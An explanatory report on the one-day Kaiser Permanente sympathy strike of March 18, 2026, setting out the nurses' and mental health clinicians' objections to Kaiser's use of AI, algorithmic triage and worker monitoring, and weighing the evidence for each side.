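# The Kaiser nurses' sympathy strike of March 18, 2026, and the dispute over AI in health care

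## What happened on March 18, 2026

On March 18, 2026, the California Nurses Association (CNA) called more than 23,000 registered nurses at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California out on a one-day sympathy strike. They struck in support of about 2,400 psychologists, social workers and other mental health clinicians in a different union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), who walked out the same morning. The nurses had no contract demands of their own pending with Kaiser. The clinicians said Kaiser was giving parts of their work to artificial intelligence and wanted to be free to give it more. Kaiser denied this.

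### Kaiser and the three unions

Kaiser Permanente, based in Oakland, California, is a health insurer that also runs the hospitals and clinics that treat its members. It is one of the largest not-for-profit health plans in the United States, with 12.6 million members, 600 medical offices and 40 hospitals, according to the Associated Press's *Another strike sends 31,000 Kaiser Permanente health care workers to picket lines* (2026). The striking clinicians work in the Bay Area, the Central Valley and Sacramento, where Kaiser has about 4.6 million patients. Kaiser's double role matters in this dispute because it both employs the therapists and decides how new patients get to see them.

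Three unions had members on the picket lines. CNA represents Kaiser's registered nurses in Northern California. It has more than 100,000 members across the state and belongs to National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the country. NUHW has 19,000 members in California and Hawaii, including more than 4,700 mental health professionals at Kaiser. Only the northern group of these professionals struck, because their colleagues in Southern California had settled their own contract in 2025. Local 39 of the International Union of Operating Engineers represents Kaiser's stationary engineers, who run and repair the heating, power and other equipment in its buildings.

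The nurses and engineers were on a sympathy strike, in which workers with no demand of their own at stake strike in support of other strikers. Refusing to cross a picket line can be enough. NUHW's *Statewide Strike Questions and Answers*, written for an earlier walkout at Kaiser, told members of other unions that they would be taking part in a sympathy strike if they honored NUHW's picket lines.

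The clinicians' own walkout was an unfair labor practice strike. An unfair labor practice is conduct by an employer or union that US labor law forbids, such as changing working conditions without first bargaining over the change. A union that thinks an employer has committed one can file a charge, or formal accusation, with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law. Its members can also strike in protest, with stronger job protection than in a strike over pay. NUHW alleged in its charge that Kaiser had unilaterally overhauled its triage of mental health patients, the step that decides how urgently a patient needs care and what kind.

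Unions at Kaiser had supported one another's strikes before. When NUHW called a five-day strike for December 2018, CNA and Local 39 both gave notice of sympathy strikes for the same days, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Notices received for NUHW strike, CNA and Local 39 sympathy strikes*, in which Kaiser complained that both unions had settled contracts with it earlier that year. In 2021, thousands of Kaiser health care workers from other unions walked out in sympathy with Local 39's engineers on the 62nd day of the engineers' strike over pay, KQED reported. Because this practice is older than the dispute over AI, AI is not the whole explanation for the nurses' strike of 2026.

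### From the expired contract to the strike

Kaiser and NUHW began bargaining over a new contract for the clinicians in July 2025. The old contract expired on September 30 with no agreement near. From late January to Saturday, February 21, 2026, NUHW held a vote on whether to authorize a one-day strike.

Ninety-two percent of the mental health professionals who took part in the vote were in favor, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Kaiser therapists OK 1-day strike*. NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Therapists in Northern California and Central Valley Authorize* (2026) states less precisely that 92 percent of the mental health professionals voted yes, which sounds like 92 percent of all 2,400. Neither gives the number who voted, so the share of the whole workforce that voted yes is unknown.

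The authorization vote allowed the union's leaders to call a strike, but for the moment they kept bargaining. On February 27 Kaiser presented its third comprehensive proposal, which included raises of 17.5 percent over four years, up from an earlier offer of 17 percent. By March 4 Kaiser had received notice of a strike planned for March 18. Federal law requires a union to give a health care institution at least 10 days' written notice before striking, as Kaiser Permanente (2018) pointed out in an earlier dispute with CNA. The two sides met once more before the strike, on March 12, but made no new proposals and reached no agreements.

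CNA publicly announced its sympathy strike on Monday, March 16, two days before it began, though its written notice to Kaiser presumably went in earlier, given the 10-day rule. The nurses said they were striking out of solidarity and because they shared the clinicians' worry about AI. "An injury to one of us is an injury to all of us," said Michelle Gutierrez Vo, CNA's president and a nurse at Kaiser in Fremont, in National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses to hold 24-hour sympathy strike March 18*. Dolores Trujillo, a CNA board member who works at Kaiser in Roseville, said nurses would not keep quiet while executives pushed untested AI on their patients.

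Kaiser was not bargaining with CNA at the time, and CNA's contract was still in force. In a statement that The Business Journal (2026), a Fresno newspaper, printed the day before the strike, Kaiser said that sympathy strikes would neither bring an agreement with NUHW closer nor help CNA in its own coming negotiations. It accused both unions of spreading a false story about AI. On March 16, Kaiser Permanente (2026) also wrote directly to the clinicians, urging them to confirm that they would come to work on the 18th.

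### The pickets and the patients

Strikers picketed Kaiser medical centers in five cities. The unions had planned for the pickets to start at 6 a.m. in Oakland and Sacramento and at 8 a.m. in Fresno, Santa Clara and Santa Rosa, and to end at 2 p.m. in all five cities. The strike extended beyond those cities because CNA had called on nurses across Northern California to strike, so the Business Journal's statement that it would affect five Kaiser locations is too narrow.

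The main event was in Oakland, where picketers left the medical center shortly before noon and marched down Broadway to Kaiser's corporate headquarters for a rally. The fullest account is *Kaiser mental health therapists strike to uphold patient care* (2026), by a reporter who was there for People's World, a labor-movement newspaper clearly sympathetic to the unions. CNA's executive director, Puneet Maharaj, spoke alongside NUHW's president, Sophia Mendoza, and several local elected officials. Maharaj told the crowd that AI must not replace human contact in health care.

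The strike's effect on patients is harder to establish. Kaiser said that its facilities were open. It told KTVU, for *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*, that it had contingency plans to keep its hospitals staffed but might have to reschedule some appointments. LACERA, the pension agency for Los Angeles County employees, told its members in *Kaiser Permanente One-Day Strike Expected to Affect Northern California Locations* that Kaiser might postpone some appointments and would contact the people affected. A Kaiser spokesman in Fresno went further and said that the strike "shouldn't impact service delivery."

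All of these statements come from Kaiser or repeat what it had said, and all but the remark about open facilities are forecasts. Kaiser's next public message to the clinicians, *Bargaining continues with key proposals on the table* (2026), mentions the strike but doesn't give the number of postponed visits. A state investigation found that Kaiser cancelled 11,803 therapy appointments during the clinicians' ten-week strike in 2022, or roughly 236 per working day. A single day with two weeks' warning is much easier to plan around than ten weeks, so the number for March 18 could well have been lower. The 2022 figure also covers only therapy, so it doesn't show how the nurses' absence affected medical and surgical care.

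### How long it lasted, and how many nurses took part

Sources disagree about the length of the strike, but the evidence is much stronger for 24 hours than for any other figure, because the two sides of the dispute agree on it. NUHW's *2,400 Kaiser mental health therapists to strike on Wednesday, March 18* (2026) gave the hours as 6 a.m. on Wednesday to 6 a.m. on Thursday, and Kaiser Permanente (2026) described the notice it had received in the same terms. CNA announced the same hours for the nurses. KTVU reported that the strike ran for 12 hours, from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., which looks like a mistake. The Business Journal gave 8 a.m. to 2 p.m., but those were the hours of the Fresno picket line, which could end while the strike continued.

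CNA called out more than 23,000 nurses. The figure first appeared as a forecast on March 16, when the San Francisco Chronicle, as summarized in KFF Health News' *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI*, wrote that the union said this many members would take part. By the day of the strike, it was being reported as actual turnout. The Associated Press report that Newsday carried said more than 23,000 nurses had joined the clinicians, and KTVU put about 23,000 of them on the picket lines. NUHW repeated the figure in its own account afterwards. None of these reports gives a count of nurses who stayed away from work, and neither does Kaiser's message of April 2.

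The true figure was probably lower. Hospitals staff their wards in shifts, so many of the 23,000 nurses would have been off duty that Wednesday anyway. The picket lines can't have held close to 23,000 either. That would have meant an average of 4,600 nurses at each of the five sites, but the crowd that marched in Oakland numbered in the hundreds, according to both People's World and NUHW, and included therapists and supporters. Picket attendance is limited evidence of how many nurses struck, though, since a nurse can strike by staying home. Kaiser's facilities stayed open, which could mean either that most nurses came to work or that Kaiser brought in replacements.

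The figure of 2,400 clinicians is also the number NUHW bargains for in the region, not a count of those who struck. Newser's *Mental Health Staffs Walk Out Over AI Policies* (2026), summarizing a KQED report, more carefully said "up to 2,400." The unions' announcements gave no figure for the engineers. Based on the number of workers represented, the nurses outnumbered the clinicians they were supporting by nearly ten to one, but it is unknown how many nurses gave up a day's pay to strike.

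### The other Kaiser strike of early 2026

The March 18 strike is easy to confuse with a much larger one that had ended three weeks earlier. On January 26, about 31,000 members of the United Nurses Associations of California/Union of Health Care Professionals (UNAC/UHCP) walked out at Kaiser facilities in California and Hawaii, about 27,000 of them in Southern California. UNAC/UHCP also represents registered nurses, along with pharmacists, midwives, physician assistants and others, but it is a separate union from CNA. It bargains with Kaiser as part of the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which includes neither CNA nor NUHW. Its strike had no return date set in advance and lasted four weeks. UNAC/UHCP's *Largest open-ended health care strike in U.S. history ends at Kaiser Permanente* (2026) announced that members would return to work on February 24, after what the union called significant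 movement in the talks.

The confusion grew because UNAC/UHCP announced on Friday, March 20, two days after the clinicians' strike, that its members had ratified new contracts, meaning they had voted to accept a tentative agreement. The contracts raise wages by 21.5 percent and run until September 30, 2029, according to Pasadena Now's *Kaiser Permanente Nurses Ratify Contracts After Year of Strikes* (2026). Some outlets illustrated that news with pictures of the wrong strike. In Piedmont Exedra's *After multiple strikes, Kaiser workers ratify new contract, ending labor dispute* (2026), the caption under a photograph of NUHW's clinicians in Oakland describes their walkout as "part of a broader labor dispute that ended with a newly ratified contract."

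The UNAC/UHCP contracts did not cover the clinicians, whose dispute went on for months. NUHW and Kaiser bargained again on March 25 and March 31. In June, after 34 sessions without a contract, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told the clinicians that talks had stalled and that both sides had agreed to mediation. In November 2026, NUHW's *News & Updates* reported that the 2,400 clinicians had ratified their own four-year contract, which included protections concerning AI.

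## What the nurses objected to

The nurses had their own objections to Kaiser's use of AI, but National Nurses United did not name any incident or any tool that nurses use in its strike announcement. The details come from a protest in 2024, principles and a survey that the national union published that spring, pickets in September 2025, and an investigation of Kaiser's telephone nurses published in July 2026, almost four months after the strike.

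### Judgment at the bedside and on the telephone

The nurses' basic principle is that software should not override or replace the judgment of the nurse looking after the patient, whether at the bedside or on the telephone. National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* argues that a nurse can notice signs that something is wrong which may never reach the patient's record, such as the smell of the patient's breath, the tone of their skin or a change in their manner. Software works from what someone has typed or a sensor has picked up. Nurses on a busy ward often can't enter their notes until later, so the record lags behind the patient's condition.

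Hospitals use software to estimate each patient's acuity, meaning how ill or fragile the patient is, and from that how many hours of nursing the patient will need. In a 2024 press release from National Nurses United, Cathy Kennedy, a CNA president who then worked at Kaiser in Roseville, described how one error can lead to another. If the software underrates how sick the patients are, the ward gets too few nurses. Those nurses have less time to keep the records current, so the software underrates the patients again. Kennedy gave no staffing figures, so it is unclear how often this happens at Kaiser. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it explains why nurses see a scoring tool as a danger to patients.

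The nurses also worry about being blamed. A nurse may risk her license by following a bad recommendation, since the hospital and the software company might both refuse liability. If she overrides the recommendation, she may have to answer to her manager. The worry extends beyond unions that are bargaining with employers. The American Nurses Association (2026), a professional association, listed unclear liability among the risks of AI, along with the erosion of professional judgment through overreliance on it.

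### The protest of April 2024

CNA had been making this case against Kaiser for two years before the strike. On April 22, 2024, its members rallied outside Kaiser's San Francisco Medical Center while Kaiser held a conference featuring its use of AI. KQED's *Nurses Warn Patient Safety at Risk as AI Use Spreads* (2024) reported a crowd of about 200. The nurses wanted health care companies to pause the rollout of new AI tools and let nurses review each one before deploying it.

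The nurses had specific complaints about three systems. One was the Advance Alert Monitor, which analyzes electronic health records at 21 Kaiser hospitals in Northern California and alerts a nursing team when a patient is at risk of serious decline. CNA's Michelle Gutierrez Vo said it produced false alarms and missed some patients who were getting worse. E.C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser in Modesto, told National Nurses United's magazine that he could spend close to an hour following up on false alerts, and that he found the sickest patients by asking their nurses. Kaiser said the system saves about 500 lives a year. Both claims can be true, because a system that raises false alarms and misses some patients can still identify others in time.

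Nurses also objected to the acuity scores that Kaiser gets from software made by the company Epic, because they think the patient records behind the scores are incomplete. In *KP-CNA Bargaining Update #15*, Kaiser Permanente defended replacing a system from the 1980s with Epic's, saying that the new one takes clinical information directly from the patient's record and accurately reflects the care provided. Kaiser also proposed contract language that would let nurses take part in discussing the rollout and the training.

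The remaining system, Desktop Medicine, sorts the messages that patients send to their doctors. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reported a hypothetical example from Gutierrez Vo. In it, a patient who has had a heart attack asks for more nitroglycerin because of some chest discomfort. The software detects the mention of the medication and routes the message to the pharmacy as a routine refill, whereas a nurse would have recognized a possible emergency. Kristine Lee, a Kaiser doctor who helps run its virtual medicine program, said that doctors needed help with overflowing inboxes.

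Kaiser answered in 2024 that its AI tools don't make medical decisions or replace human assessment. Gutierrez Vo partly agreed, telling Local News Matters that systems such as Epic were not directly replacing nurses. She objected that they influenced staffing decisions and that Kaiser had brought them in without asking nurses.

### The union's seven principles

In the same week as the protest, National Nurses United issued a "Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights" for AI. It has seven principles:

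1. **Person-to-person care.** Patients have a right to in-person care from licensed professionals, and AI must not displace those workers or erode their skills.
2. **Safety.** New technology needs testing and approval before it reaches the market, and a regulator should go on monitoring it. Developers and the employers who deploy it must show that it is safe.
3. **Privacy.** Collecting data on patients or nurses requires their informed consent, and employers may not profit from the data.
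4. **Transparency.** Patients and workers can find out what data an employer holds on them, and clinicians can see the evidence behind a recommendation.
5. **Professional judgment.** Clinicians may override software when that is clinically appropriate, "without the threat of discipline or discharge."
6. **Autonomy.** Patients and workers may refuse data collection and surveillance, and AI may diagnose or treat only patients who have opted in.
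7. **Collective advocacy.** Unions can bargain over whether and how an employer introduces a technology, before the employer selects it.

The principle on professional judgment is the most relevant to Kaiser. Kaiser says that a human being always makes the decision. That may well be true, but a nurse isn't really free to disagree with the software if doing so lowers her performance score. The principle on collective advocacy goes further than Kaiser's offer on Epic. Kaiser offered to let nurses discuss how to introduce a system it had already chosen, but the union wants to bargain over whether to have the system at all.

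The document defines AI very broadly, including both programs that support clinical decisions and programs that monitor and manage workers, which is why the dispute over AI includes call timers and scheduling software. This breadth makes the nurses' case harder to test as a whole, because evidence that an early-warning alarm works doesn't help evaluate a program that times telephone calls.

Two of the document's demands are also in some tension. It states that hands-on care can never be automated, which no trial could disprove, but it also asks for safety tests, which only make sense if the results can change someone's mind. In practice, the nurses seem to put more weight on testing. Deb Capistrano, a nurse at Kaiser San Francisco, said in an August 2026 announcement from National Nurses United that new technology must be tested and regulated and that nurses must have a say in its introduction,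 conditions that a tool could meet.

### The survey of nurses

National Nurses United ran its survey from January 18 to March 4, 2024, and published the results that May. More than 2,300 registered nurses responded, all union members. Several of the most striking percentages apply only to nurses whose employers use a particular kind of software, so the table states which group each figure covers.

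| Response | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed that they trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI | 60% | All respondents |
| Employer had introduced new devices or changes to electronic records in the past year | 40% | All respondents |
| Employer uses algorithms to estimate acuity and hours of nursing care | 50% | All respondents |
| Own assessment doesn't match the computer's acuity score | 69% | Nurses whose employers use such algorithms |
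| A computer generates hand-offs, the reports that pass a patient from one nurse to the next | About 12% | All respondents |
| Automated hand-offs don't match own assessment | 48% | Nurses whose employers use them |
| Cannot change software-generated assessments, such as pain scores | 29% | Nurses in facilities with devices that capture images and sound |
| Cannot change scores that predict a patient's outcome, complications or discharge | 40% | Nurses in facilities that use such scores |

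The 69 percent figure covers only the half of respondents whose employers use acuity algorithms, so it equals about 35 percent of the whole sample, or roughly 800 nurses. The figure for automated hand-offs equals about 6 percent of the whole sample, or roughly 130 nurses.

I would trust the survey as evidence that these problems exist and not as a measure of how common they are.

The press release omits the response rate and how the union chose or reached the nurses. About 1 percent of the union's roughly 225,000 members took part, and nurses already unhappy with their employer's software had more reason to respond. The sample was national, so it can't show what share of Kaiser's nurses had these experiences. A mismatch between a nurse's assessment and a computer's doesn't show which was right, or whether the computer's score was too low or too high.

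Surveys by other organizations found more mixed views. The American Nurses Foundation, a charity linked to the professional association, surveyed nurses the month the union's survey closed. According to McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI*, between 63 and 70 percent of nurses rated AI "very helpful" for each of eight possible uses. The share who called it "very risky" ranged from 18 percent for improving productivity to 38 percent for diagnosis and clinical decision support. These results are compatible with the union's, because a nurse can find a tool useful and still distrust the employer who introduces it. Like the union, the nurses surveyed saw the most risk in software that affects clinical judgment.

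The trade site Nurse.org reported in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* that 53 percent of nurses who use AI trust it for patient care, compared with 12 percent of those who don't use it. Using AI may build trust, or nurses who already trust it may be more likely to use it. But McKinsey's *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing* (2026) found that wider use will probably require evidence of safety, clear accountability and openness about how the tools work. The union's principles include all three.

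### Kaiser's advice nurses

The most detailed account of how monitoring affects nurses' judgment at Kaiser is The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). The Markup, an investigative newsroom that is now part of CalMatters, published it on July 9, after the strike, but most of what it describes happened before the strike. Its reporters spoke to seven current and former advice nurses, who assess and advise patients by phone. About 1,000 of CNA's 25,000 Kaiser nurses work in call centers. The three interviewees who gave their names had all helped represent or organize colleagues, so they knew of more cases than their own, but they also had a stake in the contract talks CNA was about to begin.

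The nurses' main complaint is about ordinary monitoring that doesn't require AI. They said that nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call are routinely criticized or called to a performance meeting, and that call time counts toward a monthly score. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse in Vallejo and a union steward, had accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers found nothing wrong with a call except its length. Kaiser denied this, saying that it does not use average handle time, the call-center term for the average length of a call, to assess performance or enforce limits. The two accounts could both be partly true if managers question individual long calls without scoring the average. A nurse's monthly score sheet would largely settle the question, but The Markup's article doesn't cite one.

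The nurses also described software that tries to predict each day whether they are being unproductive or answering calls too slowly. The Markup doesn't say whether this software uses AI. Kaiser replied in general terms that its call-center tools support quality assurance and that people review and oversee them.

Nurses also said that they have to follow a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice per call. Pa Vue, who has worked in call centers for most of the past decade, had seen colleagues lose points for going against the software's recommendation based on their professional opinion. Of the practices described in the investigation, this comes closest to directly breaching the union's principle on professional judgment, whether the recommendation came from AI or from a fixed set of rules. Kaiser said that its performance evaluations help improve outcomes for patients,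 but The Markup reported no specific answer from Kaiser about overriding the software.

Only one of the call-center tools was clearly AI. In the summer of 2024 Kaiser began testing a program that rated empathy and tone in the voices of nurses and patients. One nurse, who asked not to be named, said that it did not reflect what the job involves and graded nurses wrongly "all the time." Nurses petitioned for more transparency, for patients' privacy and for the right to use their professional judgment. The tests ended in November 2024, 16 months before the strike, though union representatives heard that managers might bring the program back. Kaiser declined to answer questions about the program, including whether patients had known about it.

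Most of the harm the nurses described was care they held back. One nurse took a call in 2025 from an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. The nurse at first thought the woman was suicidal, then realized she was in shock and needed to talk. The nurse wanted to stay on the line and comfort her but stopped herself, fearing a lower score and a reprimand. Alvarez Sanchez did stay with a suicidal man for more than an hour until the police reached him, knowing the call would throw off her average for weeks. Vue lost points for repeating advice to a patient who she feared had a heart problem. Calls through an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more, so a 15-minute norm would most affect patients who don't speak English well.

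None of this shows that a patient was physically harmed. The nurses can't know, because their contact with the patient ends with the call. CalMatters requested records from California's managed care regulator in 2024 and found no patient complaints about the length of Kaiser's calls. That is only weak reassurance, because patients can't tell when a nurse has cut advice short to protect a score, and the request came before the 2025 calls.

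The nurses also find it hard to say how much AI they work with. Their contract requires Kaiser to notify the union of new technology, but CNA says this doesn't always happen. The union has asked members to report any new tool they come across. Kaiser refused to give The Markup a list of its AI systems.

### Layoffs

The strikers who voiced fear of losing their jobs to AI on March 18 were mainly therapists. KQED's *Northern California Kaiser Therapists Hold 1-Day Strike Over AI, Patient Care Concerns* (2026) quoted Leemore Federman, a therapist in San Leandro who worried that Kaiser might lay off its own therapists and send more patients to outside contractors. In WSWS's *25,000 Kaiser healthcare workers carry out one-day strike*, an unnamed therapist said that the threat of replacement was one of her main reasons for striking. WSWS is a socialist site hostile to both Kaiser and the unions'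 leaders. Neither these two reports nor KTVU's quoted a nurse.

The Business Journal wrote that Kaiser's nurses feared for their jobs, but in its announcement CNA attributed the fear of replacement to NUHW and said, on the nurses' behalf, only that AI cannot replace health care workers.

In August 2025, nurses rallied against Kaiser's plan to lay off 42 registered nurses and nurse practitioners from its outpatient clinics in San Rafael, about a quarter of the nurses there, according to the union's magazine, National Nurse (2025). They argued that patients already waited weeks or months for appointments and that Kaiser had made nearly $13 billion the year before. The magazine doesn't connect the San Rafael cuts to any AI system. Nurses raised layoffs and technology together on September 23, when they picketed 22 Kaiser facilities over layoffs, wages and untested technology, and Gutierrez Vo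 said that technology such as AI could not replace nurses. Kaiser rejected the complaints about care. In a statement carried by ABC7's *Kaiser Permanente nurses hit picket line to protest recent layoffs and AI*, it said CNA was using the day to gain visibility.

The union's membership figures also count against the idea that AI was already causing mass layoffs. CNA said it represented 24,000 Kaiser nurses in April 2024, nearly 25,000 in the summer of 2025 and more than 25,000 in August 2026. These round numbers suggest slow growth, though they don't show whether staffing kept pace with the number of patients or their needs. The 42 San Rafael positions were less than 0.2 percent of the total. Kaiser said on March 18 that it had never laid off mental health clinicians in Northern California, but that statement didn't cover nurses.

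The nurses' argument is stronger on hours and tasks than on layoffs, because an employer can use fewer nurses on a shift without dismissing anyone. National Nurses United says that acuity software leads hospitals to send nurses home early or call them in for overtime at short notice. CNA says it stopped a trial at Kaiser that would have used cameras in place of the nurses who sit with confused patients. If that is right, the trial is the most direct case of technology taking over nurses' work at Kaiser, but it would not have counted as a layoff if Kaiser had moved those nurses elsewhere. When nurses picketed again in September 2026 over staffing and AI, Kaiser said that it meets or exceeds the state's staffing rules, according to KALW's *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and AI* (2026). That answers only part of the complaint, because a hospital can meet the legal minimum and still cut staff.

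### Worker safety

Before the strike, CNA called AI "potentially unsafe," referring to patients. Its announcement mentioned no injuries to nurses or citations from a workplace safety agency. Coverage of the strike often mentioned penalties Kaiser had paid to state and federal regulators in recent years, but these concerned patients' access to mental health care, not staff safety.

In later accounts, the advice nurses did raise their own health, saying that the pace of work wears them down. They used to have around 10 minutes after a call to finish their notes or collect themselves. Now they typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy, even after a call with someone who is suicidal or near death. A manager may allow more time after an especially hard call. Alvarez Sanchez said that nurses already felt harassed by monitoring and that the AI trial made this worse. She had not seen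 anyone fired over long calls, but she feared that the pressure would push nurses to quit or retire early.

Research on other call centers makes this plausible. Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Sean O'Brady of McMaster University surveyed call centers in four countries in 2023. According to The Markup's summary of their results, using AI to manage or monitor workers gave them less time between calls and made them more likely to feel emotionally drained. Nearly half the respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful. The survey did not include Kaiser's nurses, whose short gaps between calls could come from staffing levels as much as from software.

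### Palantir

After the strike, the nurses also campaigned against Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US military and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On September 30, 2026, CNA members in San Francisco for the union's convention marched to ICE's offices there to demand that hospitals drop the company. Gazetteer SF's *Nurses union takes to Market Street to demand ‘Palantir out!’* (2026) reported hundreds of marchers, while Gutierrez Vo estimated 1,500. Natasha Kaur, who said she was a Kaiser nurse, told the paper that she and her colleagues worried about AI interfering with staffing, such as by pulling nurses off shifts to save money. Other nurses feared that Palantir would give patients' data, including their citizenship status, to immigration authorities.

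It is doubtful whether Kaiser uses Palantir's software. Many of the nurses who spoke to Gazetteer SF didn't know whether their own hospital did. *Palantir in Healthcare* (2026), a factsheet by Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee, which both campaign against the company, lists the hospital systems they had identified as customers by June 2026. Kaiser is not on the list, but the groups acknowledge that the list is incomplete, so Kaiser could still be a customer. In its August 2026 announcement *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir*, National Nurses United named HCA Healthcare and MaineHealth as users but not Kaiser.

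Kaiser's nurses might not want Palantir's software because of what it does at other hospitals. At the Cleveland Clinic, it forecasts how many patients will arrive and helps staff manage beds, nurse staffing and operating rooms. HCA, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the country, uses a Palantir-designed program called Timpani to schedule nurses at more than 80 hospitals. National Nurses United says that Timpani has moved staffing decisions from local managers to an office in Nashville. Jennifer Lloyd, a nurse at Adventist Health in San Luis Obispo, told Gazetteer SF that Palantir's software often assigns patients to infection rooms they don't need, leaving no beds for patients who do.

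The union also says that Palantir manages more than a fifth of US hospital beds. In an earlier release, National Nurses United attributed that figure to a Palantir executive, who put it at 21 percent by August 2024. An executive has an interest in giving a high figure, and "managing" a bed could mean anything from assigning patients to it to displaying it on a screen.

The national union was protesting against Palantir in February 2026 as part of the nurses' wider campaign against AI in hospitals. CNA's announcement of the March 18 strike doesn't mention the company, and there is no sign that Palantir was a reason for the walkout.

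## What the mental health clinicians objected to

The clinicians' dispute began with a change in how new patients reach a therapist. Until late 2023, Kaiser patients in Northern California who asked for mental health care spoke first to a licensed clinician. The union says most now answer questions from an unlicensed telephone operator or fill in an online questionnaire. The clinicians said the change put patients at risk and that Kaiser had refused to bargain over it.

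The most detailed descriptions come from two complaints that NUHW filed with the California Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans. The complaints give only the union's side, but they include photographs of Kaiser's telephone scripts and screenshots of the questionnaire.

### Triage by a licensed clinician

Under the old system, a psychologist, social worker or family therapist took the call, according to the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2025). Many areas had dedicated triage teams. A clinician new to the work spent four weeks watching an experienced colleague, then took calls while the colleague observed. It generally took a year to become fully competent.

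A call usually lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The clinician took a brief history, asked about thoughts of suicide or of harming others, made a preliminary diagnosis and chose the next step. Patients in crisis went to the emergency room. Those at risk but not in crisis got an urgent appointment within 48 hours, and most others got an appointment within 10 business days. The clinician could also refer patients to Kaiser's addiction service or to an outside therapist. Clinicians listened to the caller's tone and pace of speech as well as the answers, and could ask parents about changes in a child's sleep or appetite that the parents hadn't thought to mention.

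### The telephone operators

In January 2024 Kaiser set up a single telephone line for mental health. Its operators work from home and need only a high school diploma. Calls typically last less than three minutes, and the operators read patients one to four questions, depending on their answers. The adult script starts with thoughts of hurting oneself or someone else "currently or in the last 5 days," then covers anxiety and depression.

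Callers who say yes to the question about harm go straight to a licensed clinician at Kaiser's Regional Triage Center. The operator directs the others to an intake appointment with a therapist, a health class, the addiction service or an outside company such as AbleTo, which provides therapy online. Since April 2025 operators have also booked urgent appointments. In a message the union reproduced, a psychiatry manager at Kaiser in Oakland told staff that operators could book them when patients asked for one or said they felt worse.

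Kaiser says licensed clinicians still make all triage decisions. It told KQED, for *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, that it trains the clerical staff who book appointments to pass emergencies to clinical staff. The two sides therefore disagree about whether booking an appointment can be a clinical decision. An operator who gives an urgent appointment to a patient who asks for one isn't exercising much clinical judgment. But the union says Kaiser reserves referrals to an outside company for patients with mild to moderate symptoms. Such a referral is harder to describe as scheduling, because a person or a rule has to judge how severe the symptoms are.

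### The e-visit

The online route is Kaiser's e-visit, which it has offered for anxiety and depression since late 2023. On the opening page, Kaiser says the e-visit is only for non-urgent concerns. It tells patients to call 911 in an emergency, and to call their local clinic if they have thoughts of harming themselves, extreme changes in mood or psychotic symptoms.

Patients who continue the e-visit answer up to 15 multiple-choice questions about how often certain problems have bothered them in the past two weeks. Eight questions come from the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question screening test for depression, and seven make up the GAD-7, a similar test for anxiety. Each answer scores from 0 to 3. Kaiser leaves out the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm. The omission makes some sense if patients with such thoughts have already followed the instruction to call, but the e-visit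 relies on them to do so.

The National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) documented four e-visits, each with answers of a different severity:

| Date in 2026 | Depression score (out of 24) | Anxiety score (out of 21) | What the e-visit offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 23 | 14 (moderate) | 13 (moderate) | Virtual therapy with Meru Health, an outside company |
| June 1 | 7 (mild) | 7 (mild) | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
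| June 5 | 24 (severe) | 21 (severe) | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, another outside company, or therapy at Kaiser |
| June 8 | 1 (minimal) | 1 (minimal) | Stress-management support, self-care apps, health classes or contacting the local clinic |

The June 5 result is the most worrying. The scores are the highest possible, so this person must have answered "nearly every day" to all 15 questions. The e-visit offered therapy but included no question about suicide and no indication of how soon an appointment would be available. The union overstates the June 8 result when it says the e-visit denied the patient therapy, since one option was to contact the local clinic.

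Each recommendation appeared within seconds. In December 2025, Kaiser had written that a health care professional reviews a member's e-visit answers and that the member gets a reply within four hours. Kaiser was describing e-visits in general, which cover about 30 health concerns, so the description may be wrong for this e-visit. A clinician could also review the answers later, but it's hard to see how anyone could have reviewed them before the recommendation appeared.

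Kaiser calls the e-visit an additional way to get care and says every screen shows a number for reaching a live person. That person may well be an operator at first, because Kaiser was routing new patients' calls to local clinics through the same central line, according to the union's 2025 complaint.

### How much of this is AI

The only step known to involve AI comes after triage, when the patient sees a therapist.

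| Step | What decides or does the work | Is it AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's questions | A script with set questions and branches | No, fixed rules |
| Rating the caller's distress | What Kaiser calls "built-in logic and algorithm" | Kaiser has not described it further |
| Assessment at the Regional Triage Center | A licensed clinician | No |
| E-visit questions | Items from two standard tests | No, fixed questions with fixed scores |
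| E-visit recommendation | Software that responds to the answers | Kaiser says no, but has not described the technology |
| Notes of the therapy appointment | Abridge, an AI scribe, which records the visit and drafts the note | Yes |

Kaiser's denials that the e-visit uses AI vary in strength. According to San Jose Inside, Kaiser said that the screenings were not AI. Kaiser spokesperson Lena Howland said more narrowly in CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) that the tool doesn't use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or determine medical necessity. She gave no details of the technology. The four documented results fit a simple rule that adds up the scores and looks up the matching options, which would not need AI. But four results can't rule out something more complex. Kaiser could settle the question by publishing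 the rule.

In its strike announcement, the National Union of Healthcare Workers called the software "a form of artificial intelligence." Carolyn Staehle, a Kaiser therapist in San Francisco, argued more carefully in the same announcement that whatever Kaiser calls the software, it isn't a human being. I think hers is the better argument, because a patient sent to the wrong place is no better off if the mistake came from a simple scoring rule than if it came from an AI model. Whether the software is AI does matter for the evidence, since studies of AI triage may have little bearing on a scored questionnaire.

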